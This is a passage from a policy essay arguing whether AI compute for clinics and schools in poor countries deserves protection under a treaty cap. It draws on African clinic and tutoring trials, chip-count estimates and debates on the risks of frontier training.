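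Awkwardly, whether a use counts as subsistence depends partly on what a society has already built. Driving emissions that are luxuries in a city with good buses may be necessities in a city designed for cars. People in both cities have the same interest in getting around, but those in the second need more fuel to do it. Suppose a benefits agency closes its counters, dismisses its clerks and takes claims only through an AI system. A year later, poor families need that system in order to eat. Since the second condition concerns the alternatives available at the time of use, the system's computing now qualifies as subsistence, even though the agency created the need.

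A floor based on present dependence would therefore reward countries for replacing people with AI, and the countries that have done this most are probably rich. Duus-Otterström argues, in the case of emissions, that an avoidable need is still a need, but that its avoidability affects who is to blame and who should remedy it. A cap could apply this principle by protecting the agency's computing for a few years and requiring the agency to reopen its counters within that time.

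Others prefer widening access to reducing dependence. *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (2025) argues that access to AI should be a civil right but acknowledges that unrestricted access conflicts with limits on energy. *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (2025) asks whether some models will become so elementary that excluding people from them violates their human rights, but it advises caution about adding to the list of rights. If that happens, AI will resemble literacy in Miller's account, and people in countries without it will need it because everyone else has it.

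### Six uses

Flood forecasting is the easiest case. People who receive a warning in time can escape, so the interest at stake is survival. Conventional forecasts work best with long records from river gauges, which many poor countries lack, and an AI model can partly make up for this by learning from rivers elsewhere. Once trained, it may also use less computing than a detailed physical simulation, in which case the second condition favours AI. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh doubt that many standard uses of AI are necessary to secure human rights, but they mention predicting extreme weather as a possible exception. The computing qualifies on either view, provided that the warnings reach people who have somewhere to go.

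Clinical decision support can also qualify where doctors are scarce. For example, a nurse describes a sick child's symptoms, and an AI system suggests a diagnosis and lists danger signs. More doctors would be better, but they will not arrive in time for this child, so the realistic alternative is a printed protocol or a simple phone program that works through a fixed list of questions. The AI system's computing counts as subsistence only if it catches illnesses that these would miss, which trials would need to test. In a city hospital with a specialist available, the same software would usually be a convenience.

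An AI school tutor does not count as a subsistence use on the survival view. On the decency view, it depends on what the tutor teaches and to whom. A tutor that teaches children to read in a class of eighty can count if recorded lessons and simple exercise software do not work nearly as well, but one that prepares well-taught teenagers for competitive university entrance does not. Reglitz makes the same distinction for education in general, arguing that a child's interest in basic schooling is strong enough to oblige others to pay for it, but a child's interest in specialised private tutoring is not, however useful the tutoring would be.

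Scoring benefit claims for fraud does not count as a subsistence use, because it can damage the vital interest that the benefit serves and because there are good alternatives, such as random audits or an ordinary statistical model that runs on a laptop. A government might defend the scoring by saying that money lost to fraud does not reach hungry families, but the scoring can also cut off families who are entitled to the money. Suppose a million people claim a benefit and 1% of them are cheating. A system that catches 80% of the cheats and wrongly flags 5% of honest claimants will flag 8,000 cheats and 49,500 honest people. If the agency stops payments when the system raises a flag, about six in seven of the people who lose their income will have done nothing wrong. A system that found eligible families who had never claimed would have a much better case, although it might use nearly the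 same software.

Training a model for an under-served language is harder to judge, because speakers usually need the model only so that clinics and schools can understand them. Companies may not supply the tools. *Legal Infrastructure for Inclusive Tech Development* (Effoduh, Eze and Ufot, 2024) gives the example of speech recognition for Zulu or Yoruba, which large technology firms have little commercial reason to perfect. Masakhane, an open collective of African researchers, tries to fill such gaps with shared data and models. If the nurse's system cannot work in her patients' language, the training that fixes this has the same claim to count as subsistence as the system itself. It keeps that claim even if people later use the model to write song lyrics, because the clinics alone would have required the whole training run, but the compute used to write the lyrics does not qualify. Fine-tuning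 an existing model will often be enough, however, and where it is, a government that trains a large national model from scratch uses far more compute than the need requires.

AI-generated entertainment video does not count as subsistence. It could pass the first condition on a generous view of decency, since Braybrooke includes recreation among basic needs, but it fails the second because people can enjoy music, football or an ordinary film with far less computing. It would still be unfair to call all such video a luxury. Duus-Otterström finds the contrast between subsistence and luxury too crude and prefers to rank non-subsistence emissions by how frivolous they are. Driving a large car to collect a child from school is not subsistence when there is a bus, but it is more defensible than a joyride. Similarly, a teacher's animated history lesson is more defensible than an endless feed of novelty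 clips.

### The objection that nobody needs AI to subsist

Many readers will think that compute is too advanced to count as a subsistence need. People lived for thousands of years without AI, and the worst off today lack much simpler things that surely come first, such as electricity, clean water and teachers. About 600 million Africans, or 43% of the continent's population, had no electricity in 2022, according to Effoduh and colleagues.

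Part of this objection is about what kind of thing a need is. Vinton Cerf (2012), one of the engineers who designed the internet, argued that internet access is not a human right because technology is "an enabler of rights, not a right itself". He noted that it was once hard to make a living without a horse, but the right that mattered was the right to make a living, and a right to a horse would be of little use now. Reglitz (2024), in *Human Rights as Protections of a Minimally Decent Human Life*, takes the worry seriously, since cars are useful too and that does not give everyone a human right to one.

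A reply to Cerf in Communications of the ACM argues that a right includes some means of exercising it. Freedom of the press would be worth little if the government could restrict access to printing technology. Reglitz adds that UNESCO recognises a right to literacy, which is valuable mainly because of what it lets people do.

The idea of subsistence compute does not depend on who wins that argument, because compute matters only as a means, as emissions do in Shue's later account. *Human Rights Versus Emissions Rights* (2007) likewise rejects any human right to pollute but holds that the worst-off have a right to the means to a decent life. Cerf's horse illustrates the definition. In a town where carters could not earn a living without horses, rationing fodder to the racing stables first would have been unjust, and the carters' claim to fodder would have lapsed once they had trucks.

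The objection does show that the category may be small at present. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think that in most situations, AI is not yet important or pervasive enough for people to have a human rights claim to it. In a village with no electricity, phone signal or clinic, computing may not satisfy any vital interest, so it fails the first condition until other infrastructure arrives. Small models that run on a solar-charged phone would change this in some places, but not all.

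The remaining point, about money, is often right as advice to donors. Someone with a million dollars to spend on a poor district should probably look at wells and teachers before AI, which is one reason to ask later whether a floor should provide chips, services or something else. A cap is different because it could take computing away from a health ministry that already uses it to keep patients alive, without giving the ministry wells or teachers in exchange.

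## What clinics and schools gain from AI and how much compute that takes

A health ministry needs evidence to argue that AI keeps its patients alive. Researchers have tested AI tools in working clinics and schools in Kenya, Nigeria and Ghana. Their results help in judging whether such tools serve a vital interest better than an alternative that needs less compute. Some of the studies also recorded how much people used the tools, which helps in estimating how many chips a whole country would need.

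### AI advice in Nairobi clinics

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years, complete a one-year internship and often have no doctor to consult. As an officer types, a system called AI Consult sends the notes to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. A green light means the model has flagged no problems, a yellow light comes with optional advice, and a red light marks a serious problem that the officer must acknowledge before continuing. In one case, a red warning led an officer to drop an antibiotic from a toddler's diarrhoea treatment because tests had shown no parasite that the drug would treat.

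*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) examines the system's introduction at 15 clinics. Penda randomly chose half of the officers at each clinic to receive the advice, and the study compares the two groups across nearly 40,000 visits between January and April 2025. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which officers had AI, rated the notes from 5,666 of those visits. Officers with AI made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The figures imply that the physicians found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without AI and 49% of visits with it, so the system prevented one such error for every 14 patients.

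This took coaching and feedback as well as software. During the first month, when officers had training but little follow-up, treatment errors fell by only about 4%, which could have been chance. The larger effect came after Penda appointed enthusiastic colleagues to coach the others and began telling officers how often they left red warnings unresolved. A ministry with the same model but no supervisors would probably get a result closer to the first month's.

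The effect on patients' recovery is less clear. When Penda called patients eight days later, 3.8% of those who had seen an officer with AI said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. This difference could easily be due to chance, and only about 40% of patients answered. OpenAI also paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

Three Penda employees who had worked on that study then joined outside researchers to measure patient outcomes at all 16 clinics. Their trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, Nature Medicine, 2026), randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The researchers counted treatment as failed if, within 14 days, the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed emergency or higher-level care, or suffered harm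 such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the group without it (2.0%).

After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the researchers estimated that AI lowered the odds of failure by 23%, with a plausible range from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. Before the adjustment, failures were more common in the AI group, probably because the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic, for example, supplied 23% of the AI group but only 9% of the other group. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reported a 23% decrease in failures, but that figure applies only to the adjusted odds.

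Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily miss a smaller benefit. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The results still make a very large benefit unlikely, at least in a well-run private network like Penda's. A panel of Kenyan family physicians again preferred the notes and treatment plans of officers who had AI. The panel also reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 92% safe and appropriate, but about 4% at least somewhat unsafe.

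### Better notes or better care

Physicians who judge care from notes may reward good writing rather than good care. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) report a study in Kano, Nigeria, designed to separate the two. At two private clinics, 660 patients first saw a community health worker, who wrote a care plan, received comments on it from a language model and then revised it. A physician then examined each patient independently and treated them. The physician later compared the health worker's two plans without knowing which one had used AI.

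The health workers liked the advice and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. Academic physicians who had only the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the same patients saw little or no improvement. After reading the advice, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that would have come back negative, but more needless tests for anaemia and urinary infections. They did not find significantly more disease.

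The model made almost four recommendations per patient, and its advice on tests and prescriptions was about as likely to move a plan away from the physician's as towards it. The health workers followed a third of the recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at picking the useful ones, which weakens the case for relying on a human to filter out bad advice.

The Kano results make it likely that some of the improvement in Nairobi was in the notes rather than the care, but they do not show that all of it was, because the two settings differed. Kano's health workers had less training than Penda's officers and would normally have referred many of the patients to a physician. They also used a prototype, while Penda had spent months adjusting its system and coaching its staff.

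Both clinic networks used models that are now old, and newer ones should give better advice. But when Abaluck and colleagues gave the model the symptoms the physician had recorded, the improvement in its advice closed only a small part of the gap between the health worker and the physician. If a health worker does not notice that a child is breathing too fast, a better model will not have that information either.

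Some evidence comes from places with fewer resources than Nairobi. Researchers in Rwanda collected more than 5,000 questions from community health workers and compared answers from AI systems with answers from local clinicians. The AI answers were generally better and far cheaper, though slightly worse in the local language, according to CHW Central (2026). The comparison did not measure what happened to patients afterwards. PATH's *New trial in Nigeria evaluates voice-based hotline* describes a trial of a telephone line that lets rural health workers consult an AI model without an internet connection. That trial should be more informative for the clinics that a compute floor would mainly serve.

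Donors are committing money before the results are in. In January 2026, the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million plan to bring AI tools to 1,000 clinics, or $50,000 per clinic, according to The Borgen Project. A Penda clinic handles about 25,000 visits a year, and Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the model costs four cents a patient, so a clinic that size would spend about $1,000 a year on it. Most of the $50,000 will presumably go to equipment, connections, software and training.

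### Tutors in Nigeria and Ghana

The evidence that AI helps is stronger in schools, where researchers can measure the outcome directly with a test. In *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (2025), De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues evaluated an after-school English programme at nine public secondary schools in Benin City, Nigeria. About 800 first-year students took part, according to Vota (2025). The researchers chose participants by lottery from volunteers and offered them two 90-minute sessions a week in a computer lab for six weeks in mid-2024. The students worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot that then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, while a teacher set the opening prompt and kept them on task.

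At the end of the programme, the selected students scored 0.23 standard deviations higher in English than those who had lost the lottery, enough to move an average student to about the 59th percentile. The headline figure of 0.31 is less useful because it also includes AI and digital skills, which the other students had had less chance to learn. The best evidence is the ordinary end-of-year exam, on which the selected students scored 0.21 standard deviations higher, even though it covered the whole year's English course and the programme had taught only part of that.

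The World Bank's *Reproducibility package for From Chalkboards To Chatbots* (2025) records that the bank's analysts successfully reran the calculations. This makes a computing mistake unlikely, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from AI. The selected students had up to 18 extra hours of supervised English, and a teacher using worksheets might have produced some of the same gain. They were also all volunteers, and only about half of the eligible students had volunteered. The gains were larger for girls, for students who already had good marks and for those from better-off families.

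De Simone and colleagues equate the gain to one and a half to two years of ordinary schooling. That figure is large mostly because students learn so little in an ordinary year. If 0.31 standard deviations equals two years, a normal year adds only about 0.15. They also project that a full year of sessions would raise scores by 1.2 to 2.2 standard deviations. That assumes the hundredth session would help as much as the tenth, which seems very optimistic.

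Students in Ghana used Rori, an AI mathematics tutor, through a messaging app on a phone. *Effective and Scalable Math Support* (2024) compares five schools that used Rori for two 30-minute sessions a week with six schools that did not. De Simone and colleagues report the effect as 0.36 standard deviations, which would move an average student to about the 64th percentile. The schools were assigned at random, but with only five using Rori, one excellent mathematics teacher could shift the result noticeably. The Rori students also spent an hour of study time a week on mathematics, while the others could spend that hour on something else.

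Results from other countries suggest that the teacher's presence in Benin City mattered. *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a meta-analysis updated as new studies appear, pools research on generative AI in mathematics learning. The estimated effect is 0.68 standard deviations when AI supplements regular teaching, 0.21 when students use it alone and 0.09 when it replaces a teacher. De Simone and colleagues cite an experiment in Türkiye which found that students could learn less in the long run if they used a chatbot as a crutch. If a country guarantees computing for schools because it has too few teachers, classrooms with no teacher may therefore benefit least.

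An average can also hide the fact that some people end up worse off. *Verified, not generated* (2026) reports that when researchers gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI business mentor, strong performers did better and weak ones did worse, so the average effect was zero. Governments offer small businesses similar advice, and a public AI adviser might not help the people who most need one. In Benin City, the weaker students did at least gain something.

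### What works without AI

The four cents that Agweyu and colleagues calculated covers only the use of the model. In a side analysis, they found that patients in the AI group spent about 15 cents less on antibiotics, which would more than cover that cost. They caution that the full cost of ownership could change this result. The cost of staff time could also change it. In the earlier Penda study, the typical visit took 16.4 minutes with AI and 13.0 without. If a clinical officer earns $3 an hour, the extra time costs 17 cents, about four times as much as using the model. In the later trial, the typical visit took 11 minutes in both groups, so the delay may have disappeared with practice.

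Penda had already added simple decision trees to its medical records in 2019 and 2020 to remind officers of the national guidelines for some common conditions. According to Korom and colleagues, adherence to guidelines rose from 40% to over 90% within a year, though Penda was making other improvements at the same time and had no comparison group. Such rules need almost no computing, but they were narrow, and officers still made many mistakes in taking histories and reaching diagnoses. A fair test of AI in a clinic would compare it with a good set of rules, which neither Nairobi study did.

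The other alternative is a doctor. Abaluck and colleagues cite a large randomised trial by Okeke (2023), which found that adding one physician to a public clinic in Nigeria significantly improved both care and patients' health. No AI tool tested in Nairobi or Kano has matched that. But sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, and four cents a visit will not pay for more. An AI adviser is a reasonable purchase for a clinic that cannot get a doctor, as long as efforts to provide one continue.

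Adaptive software, which picks exercises for each student from a bank of questions written by people, is a closer alternative to AI in schools. In India, an after-school programme built around it raised scores by 0.37 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.23 in Hindi over four and a half months, according to the review by De Simone and colleagues. The English gain in Benin City was the same size as the Hindi gain and took a third of the time, but the two tests are not directly comparable. Grouping children by what they already know, an approach called Teaching at the Right Level, has also worked in India, Kenya, Ghana and Zambia, and it doesn't require computers.

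Among the alternatives, adaptive software often has a per-student fee, and Teaching at the Right Level takes a lot of staff time. De Simone and colleagues estimate that their programme delivered the equivalent of 3.2 years of ordinary schooling per $100, which puts it among the most cost-effective on record. With a gain of one and a half to two years, that implies a cost of roughly $47 to $63 per student. None of that money paid for computing, because Copilot was free.

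If a treaty protects only the least compute that will do the job, it might not cover the chatbot, because the software needs far less computing to choose the next exercise from a list than the chatbot needs to hold a conversation. A ministry could still reasonably prefer the chatbot if it cannot afford the software licences, or if no one has written a question bank for its curriculum. The chatbot would be harder to justify where suitable software is already free.

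### Chips for a country of 50 million

We can estimate the computing needed to offer both services to everyone in an illustrative country of 50 million people, who each see a health worker twice a year. Each consultation takes 10,000 tokens of AI advice, counting everything the model reads and writes. The country also has 12 million pupils, who each use 20,000 tokens per school day. The model has 37 billion active parameters, meaning those it uses for any one token. Many large models leave most of their parameters idle at each step, so they need much less computation than their total size suggests. The chips run at 20% of their top speed because generating answers one token at a time leaves them waiting for data much of the time.

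The average number of chips is then

chips = (total tokens × 2 × active parameters) ÷ (top speed × 20% × seconds available)

One consultation needs 10,000 × 2 × 37 billion = 7.4 × 10^14 FLOP. An H100 running at 20% of its top speed does about 2 × 10^14 FLOP per second, so the consultation takes just under four seconds. A hundred million consultations a year would need about 12 H100s running continuously.

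A pupil's 20,000 tokens take about seven and a half seconds of chip time, twice what a consultation takes. Twelve million pupils need this every school day, so the total is about 90 million seconds a day, equivalent to about 1,040 H100s running around the clock.

People visit clinics and go to school mostly in the daytime, so a country needs more chips than its average use would require. If all use falls within eight hours, it needs three times as many, or about 36 H100s for health and 3,100 for schools. Together, these are less than 0.02% of the world's AI computing capacity.

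Penda's records can be used to test the figure for health. Korom and colleagues counted 155,450 responses from AI Consult over 20,589 visits, between seven and eight per visit, because the system checks the notes at each stage. Each check uses well over a thousand tokens of standard instructions, plus the patient's details. If we guess 2,000 tokens per check, a visit takes about 15,000, which is 50% more than the illustrative figure. The country would then need about 54 H100s for health at busy times instead of 36. Since the instructions are nearly always the same, a server could process them once and reuse the result, which might bring the number back below 36.

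No comparable count exists for the school trials, but usage can be estimated roughly from their timetables. Suppose a pair of students in Benin City exchanged messages with Copilot every two minutes, and each exchange took 300 tokens. A 90-minute session would use 13,500 tokens, or 6,750 per student. Two sessions a week would average 2,700 tokens per student per school day, about a seventh of the illustrative figure. Schools would then need about 420 H100s instead of 3,100. With a model of this size, the entire six-week programme would have taken about 30 seconds of one H100's time per student.

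The number of chips needed depends almost as much on the timetable as on total use. If every school in the country ran its sessions in the same 90 minutes of the afternoon, the country would need about 2,250 chips instead of 420, and most of them would be largely idle for the rest of the day. Schools could avoid this by staggering sessions or by renting capacity from a large data centre that serves other time zones. Idle chips would also worry inspectors, since a government could use them at night to train a model.

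### How far the estimate could move

The number of chips rises in direct proportion to both the size of the model and the number of tokens. For the same 12 million pupils, with use spread over eight hours, the H100s needed are:

| Active parameters | 2,000 tokens per pupil per day | 20,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 67 | 670 | 6,700 |
| 37 billion | 310 | 3,100 | 31,000 |
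| 400 billion | 3,400 | 34,000 | 340,000 |

The top left and bottom right cells of the table differ by a factor of 5,000. Ordinary use could reach the figures in the last column. A chatbot needs the earlier part of a conversation to make sense of the next message. The 90-minute session takes 13,500 tokens if the server stores its previous work, but about 310,000 if it rereads the whole conversation each time. Models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer also use many more tokens. Penda had a practical reason to avoid these models, because their advice could arrive too late, after the officer had sent the patient to the pharmacy.

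The estimate also depends on how efficiently the chips run. If they run at 10% of top speed instead of 20%, every number in the table doubles. Very small installations are impractical because the whole model has to fit in memory. A model with 37 billion active parameters may have more than 600 billion in total, and at one byte each, a single copy could take more than eight H100s to hold. A country of two million people could not serve its clinics with half a chip, even if that were enough computing power. It would have to share chips with its neighbours, rent them, or use a smaller model.

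Adapting the model to local languages would take little extra compute. Fine-tuning all 37 billion parameters on a billion tokens of clinic notes and textbooks would take about 2.2 × 10^20 FLOP, or 13 days on one H100 at the same 20% utilization. Other public uses, such as flood forecasting and speech recognition, would need additional compute.

Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* (2026) reports an estimate by Shikoh Gitau, a technology entrepreneur, that all of Africa needs 2.5 million GPU-hours a year (hours of work by a single AI chip) and has access to about 5% of that. The need equals about 285 chips running all year. The illustrative country's schools would use nearly twice as much, about 4.7 million GPU-hours over 190 school days. Gitau was probably estimating what African developers and researchers could use soon, rather than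 what a tutor for every child would take. The 5% figure supports this reading, because it would amount to only 14 chips, far too few to be all the AI hardware in Africa.

### What the floor would cost

At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, 3,100 H100s would cost $54 million a year, or about $4.50 per pupil. The 36 chips for health would cost about $630,000 a year, less than one cent per consultation. At the four cents per consultation that Penda paid, the whole country would spend $4 million a year. The difference is unsurprising, because OpenAI's price has to cover more than chips and GPT-4o may well be a larger model.

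The location of the chips would matter little. Lokshin (2026), in *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, modelled 85 countries and found that the cost of producing compute differs by only 12 to 20% between them. Hardware accounts for roughly 90% of the cost and sells at world prices, so cheap electricity is a small advantage, which expensive borrowing can outweigh. Lokshin estimates that a local operator pays about 29 cents more per chip-hour than a big American company if its cost of finance is ten percentage points higher. For 3,100 chips, that adds almost $8 million a year.

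A cap on chip production could cost poor countries more than that. If it doubled the price of chips, the total cost of computing would rise by about 90%, taking the bill for schools from $54 million to more than $100 million. Clinics could afford the increase because their computing would still cost only about a cent per visit, but many education ministries could not and might have to drop the tutor. A treaty could prevent this by reserving chips for such uses at the old price.

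The uncertain benefit to patients is therefore not a strong reason to leave clinics out of a floor. If AI advice turned out to be useless, the treaty would have wasted only a few dozen chips per country. Schools have better evidence of a gain but need almost a hundred times as much computing, so negotiators should examine schools' requests more closely, including whether ordinary software would be enough.

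About 6.5 billion people live in low- and middle-income countries. If all those countries had the same needs per person as the illustrative country, their combined floor would be about 410,000 H100s. That is 2.4% of the world's AI computing capacity and about a quarter of what OpenAI has. With a model of 400 billion active parameters, the floor would be 4.4 million H100s, or about a quarter of the world's capacity.

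## Whether frontier training is a luxury

Even the larger of these floors would leave about three quarters of the world's AI computing for other purposes. If clinics and schools had to compete with those purposes for chips, cutting frontier training first might be the right policy, but that does not follow from Shue's argument. A reader who accepts the argument might call frontier training a luxury, because only a few companies can afford it and delaying next year's model will not leave anyone hungry, but the word "luxury" obscures part of the difficulty.

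### Three meanings of luxury

People call something a luxury because it is frivolous, because no vital interest depends on it, or because it exceeds a fair share. A superyacht is a luxury in all three senses, but many things are luxuries in only some of them. A physics library is hardly frivolous, though most people can live decently without one. A family that heats a draughty house may use more than its fair share of fuel and still need the warmth.

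A chapter in the collection *Having Too Much* applies the idea of a fair share to the atmosphere's limited capacity to absorb greenhouse gases. It argues that people must keep their use of this capacity within a justifiable range or share the benefits of the excess fairly. The United States has about 4% of the world's people and 72% of the AI compute, so if fair shares of compute were set by population, much of its computing would be excessive, including some that its hospitals use. But unlike burning another tonne of coal, building another American data centre does not use up a fixed supply. The complaint about unequal shares becomes serious when chips are scarce or a treaty fixes their number.

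Duus-Otterström finds Shue's division between subsistence and luxury emissions too crude, because an emission can be unnecessary for any vital interest without being frivolous. Corvino (2025), in *What could justify a prohibition on the luxury emissions*, divides non-subsistence emissions into two groups. High-wealth emissions come from goods that only the very rich can afford, such as private jets, while ordinary non-subsistence emissions come from activities such as holiday flights on commercial airlines. The top 0.1% of emitters produce about 425 tonnes each a year, some 70 times the world average. Corvino argues for banning high-wealth emissions or taxing them heavily, partly because the very rich can pay an ordinary carbon price without changing their habits.

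Before reaching this conclusion, Corvino shows that protecting a minimum level of emissions for everyone does not justify capping what any one person emits. Suppose one private flight causes the same emissions as several commercial flights. Both leave the same room for poor people's subsistence emissions, so someone who cares only about subsistence cannot explain why a government should ban the jet but only tax the airline. Nor can they object to the private flight if the jet's owner first removes as much carbon from the air as the flight will emit.

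A training run that occupies 100,000 H100s for a month takes as much chip time from clinics as generating novelty videos on the same chips for a month. If the company training the model gave clinics an hour of computing for every hour it spent on training, the clinics would have no complaint about their share, but the new model would be just as dangerous. A compute floor can therefore justify putting clinics ahead of other users, but restricting frontier training more than video in a treaty requires a different reason.

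Corvino's own ceiling rests on a different principle, emissions limitarianism. It holds that when the carbon budget is very tight, emissions that are not decisive for anyone's flourishing should give way to those that are. Corvino's earlier article, *Why a uniform carbon tax is unjust* (2024), tests for waste by looking for substitutes. A private flight from Amsterdam to Paris is wasteful because trains and airlines go there too, but a private flight to the edge of the Amazon is not if the passenger is dying of a snakebite and the only antidote is there.

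Frontier training is hard to judge by this test because the same run may serve both trivial and vital purposes, and nobody knows beforehand what the model will be able to do. Training a new model only to write smoother emails would be wasteful, since existing models write emails well enough. If the run were the only route to a cure, it would resemble the flight to the antidote.

Some of the spending is probably waste, because the companies are racing each other. Corvino describes how larger superyachts raise the size other owners consider acceptable, so all the yachts get bigger and nobody gains in rank. AI companies may likewise train larger models partly because their rivals do, and their ranking might not change much if they all cut back by half. But their race also produces better models for other people to use, so "frivolous" is the wrong word for frontier training.

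### What poor countries might gain from it

The clinical officers in Nairobi used GPT-4o, and the students in Benin City used GPT-4. Both models were among the most capable in the world when OpenAI released them. The students were using GPT-4 little more than a year after its release in March 2023. If a cap had prevented OpenAI from training these models, Penda and the Nigerian schools would have had to use weaker ones. Frontier training that meets no vital interest today can therefore produce a tool that meets one in a year or two.

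The larger hope is that frontier training will advance science and medicine. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that AI far more capable than people could cure diseases and reverse ageing. About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom compares building such an AI to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

His simplest model asks whether building it now, rather than never, would lengthen the average person's remaining life. Suppose that people have 40 years left on average and that success would raise this to 1,400, because nobody would age. Building the AI then increases life expectancy if

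(1 − risk that everyone dies) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, so that people had 60 years left instead of 1,400, the highest acceptable risk would fall to 33%.

Bostrom also argues that the worse off "have less to lose and more to gain" from taking the chance. A sick or elderly person may not live long enough to benefit from a safer attempt later. Anyone who gives extra weight to the worst off, as Shue did, would have a reason to speed up frontier development. On this view, a cap that treated frontier training as a luxury would harm the people Shue wanted to protect.

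A more modest defence is that training is an investment. Computing spent on a novelty video provides little benefit after people have watched it, but a trained model can serve millions of people for years. Climate philosophers allow such investments. Duus-Otterström, for example, considers it clearly permissible to emit carbon while making solar panels, because the panels replace fossil fuel and lower total emissions. But solar panels reduce the same harm that making them causes, whereas a frontier model that discovered a malaria drug would do great good without making frontier models any easier to control. The comparison fits better when a company trains a model to develop safety methods.

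### Uncertain benefits and people who did not agree

It would be unfair to call frontier training a luxury just because its benefits are uncertain. Most medical research fails, and few people think hospitals should abandon it. The case for calling it a luxury is stronger if something less dangerous would serve as well. Researchers can use existing models, or train specialised models of proteins and drugs that need far less compute than a frontier run. Some proposed limits make exceptions for medical AI for this reason. Clinics may also gain little from the next general model, since in the Kano trial a better model did not make up for symptoms the health worker had missed.

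Benefits can also take a long time to reach poor countries. A chatbot spreads quickly because serving one more user costs a company almost nothing, but a new medicine needs trials, factories, money and health workers. From 1996, combination therapy made HIV a manageable disease in rich countries, but very few Africans received it before 2004.

Bostrom leaves aside which countries would benefit most, but the acceptable risk in his formula depends on who benefits. Someone who never received the new treatments would still have 40 years left after a success, so the acceptable risk for that person would be zero. The claim that the worse off have more to gain holds only if they get the treatments.

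Besides, the 97% figure compares building the AI now with never building it, and few people propose never building it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) points out that broad restrictions would give up benefits, which is why most proposals plan for the restrictions to end. In Bostrom's models that compare launch dates, it is often best to wait, usually for less than ten years, if the initial risk is substantial and safety research is making progress. A temporary cap could therefore be consistent with his argument, although he warns that a badly designed pause might do more harm than good.

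Delaying AI would still harm some people alive today. According to *The standard case for delaying AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, people who favour delay usually treat this harm as negligible compared with the danger of human extinction. It is harder to dismiss for someone who starts from Shue's concern for subsistence. But a catastrophe would also kill the poor people whom delay would deprive of medicine, so their interests are a reason both for and against delay.

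Frontier training also raises the question of consent. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Olle Häggström (2025) imagines a family in a taxi that reaches a canal as the bridge begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes and carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Bostrom would object that the example makes the gain look trivial. But his surgery comparison is also flawed, because a company that trains a dangerous model decides for everybody, unlike a patient who chooses an operation for himself. A surgeon could not operate on a whole ward without the patients' consent, even if the average patient would live longer.

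Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, criticizes Bostrom for not mentioning consent. He accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, and asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. About four in five people live in low- and middle-income countries, so his test would give most of the votes to the countries with the least compute. They might well say no, but if Bostrom is right about what they could gain, they might accept more risk than Americans or Europeans would. Nobody really knows. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* finds little data on public opinion outside a few countries such as the United States and Britain.

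Frontier training is a luxury mainly in the weak sense that no vital interest clearly depends on the next run. Nobody wants a treaty against orchestras or space telescopes, which are luxuries in the same sense, but frontier training differs from them in being dangerous.

### Why compute is unlike carbon

The philosopher Chad Vance observes that if a joyride does harm by emitting carbon dioxide, so does breathing, which he uses as shorthand for all subsistence emissions. Because a tonne from a hospital's generator warms the planet as much as a tonne from a yacht, the damage gives no reason to restrict one before the other, so Shue had to look at what the emissions were for.

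The danger of a unit of compute depends on what people use it for. A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes as many operations as 135 billion medical consultations of 10,000 tokens each with a model of 37 billion active parameters, or about 16 consultations for every person on Earth. If 135 billion cooking fires released as much carbon dioxide as one power station, they would do as much damage to the climate. But the consultations would use an existing model, so they would not produce a new one that might escape human control. Some of the advice might be bad, but medical regulators should deal with that danger.

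Caps on AI therefore restrict computing by danger, whereas Shue ranked emissions by need. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty, concentrates on training because governments need to act before anyone has built a dangerous system. Once such a system existed, they would have to control inference as well. A clinic's consultation is safe because the model it uses is safe, but the same amount of computing on a more dangerous model could help someone plan an attack.

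This makes operations a much less reliable measure of danger than tonnes are of warming. A tonne of carbon dioxide emitted next year will do roughly the same damage as a tonne emitted today. But the proposed treaty warns that new methods could get much more out of inference or fine-tuning, making computations that now look harmless risky. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* notes that better data and algorithms also keep improving the models developers can train under a fixed ceiling. Negotiators would therefore have to keep reassessing what a given number of operations can do.

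### Need and danger together

In climate policy, cutting the most polluting consumption often means cutting things that people need. Gough (2015), in *Macroeconomics, Climate Change and the ‘Recomposition’ of Consumption*, sorted British household consumption by how necessary it was and how much carbon it caused per pound spent. Most non-necessities were low in carbon. Food and household energy were necessities, but they were high in carbon and accounted for 40% of emissions.

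A similar table for compute shows less conflict:

| | Low danger | High danger |
|---|---|---|
| High need | A nurse uses an existing model to check a sick child's treatment | During an epidemic, researchers train a powerful biology model that could help design a vaccine or a deadlier virus |
| Low need | A company generates novelty videos | A company trains a frontier model to stay ahead of a rival |

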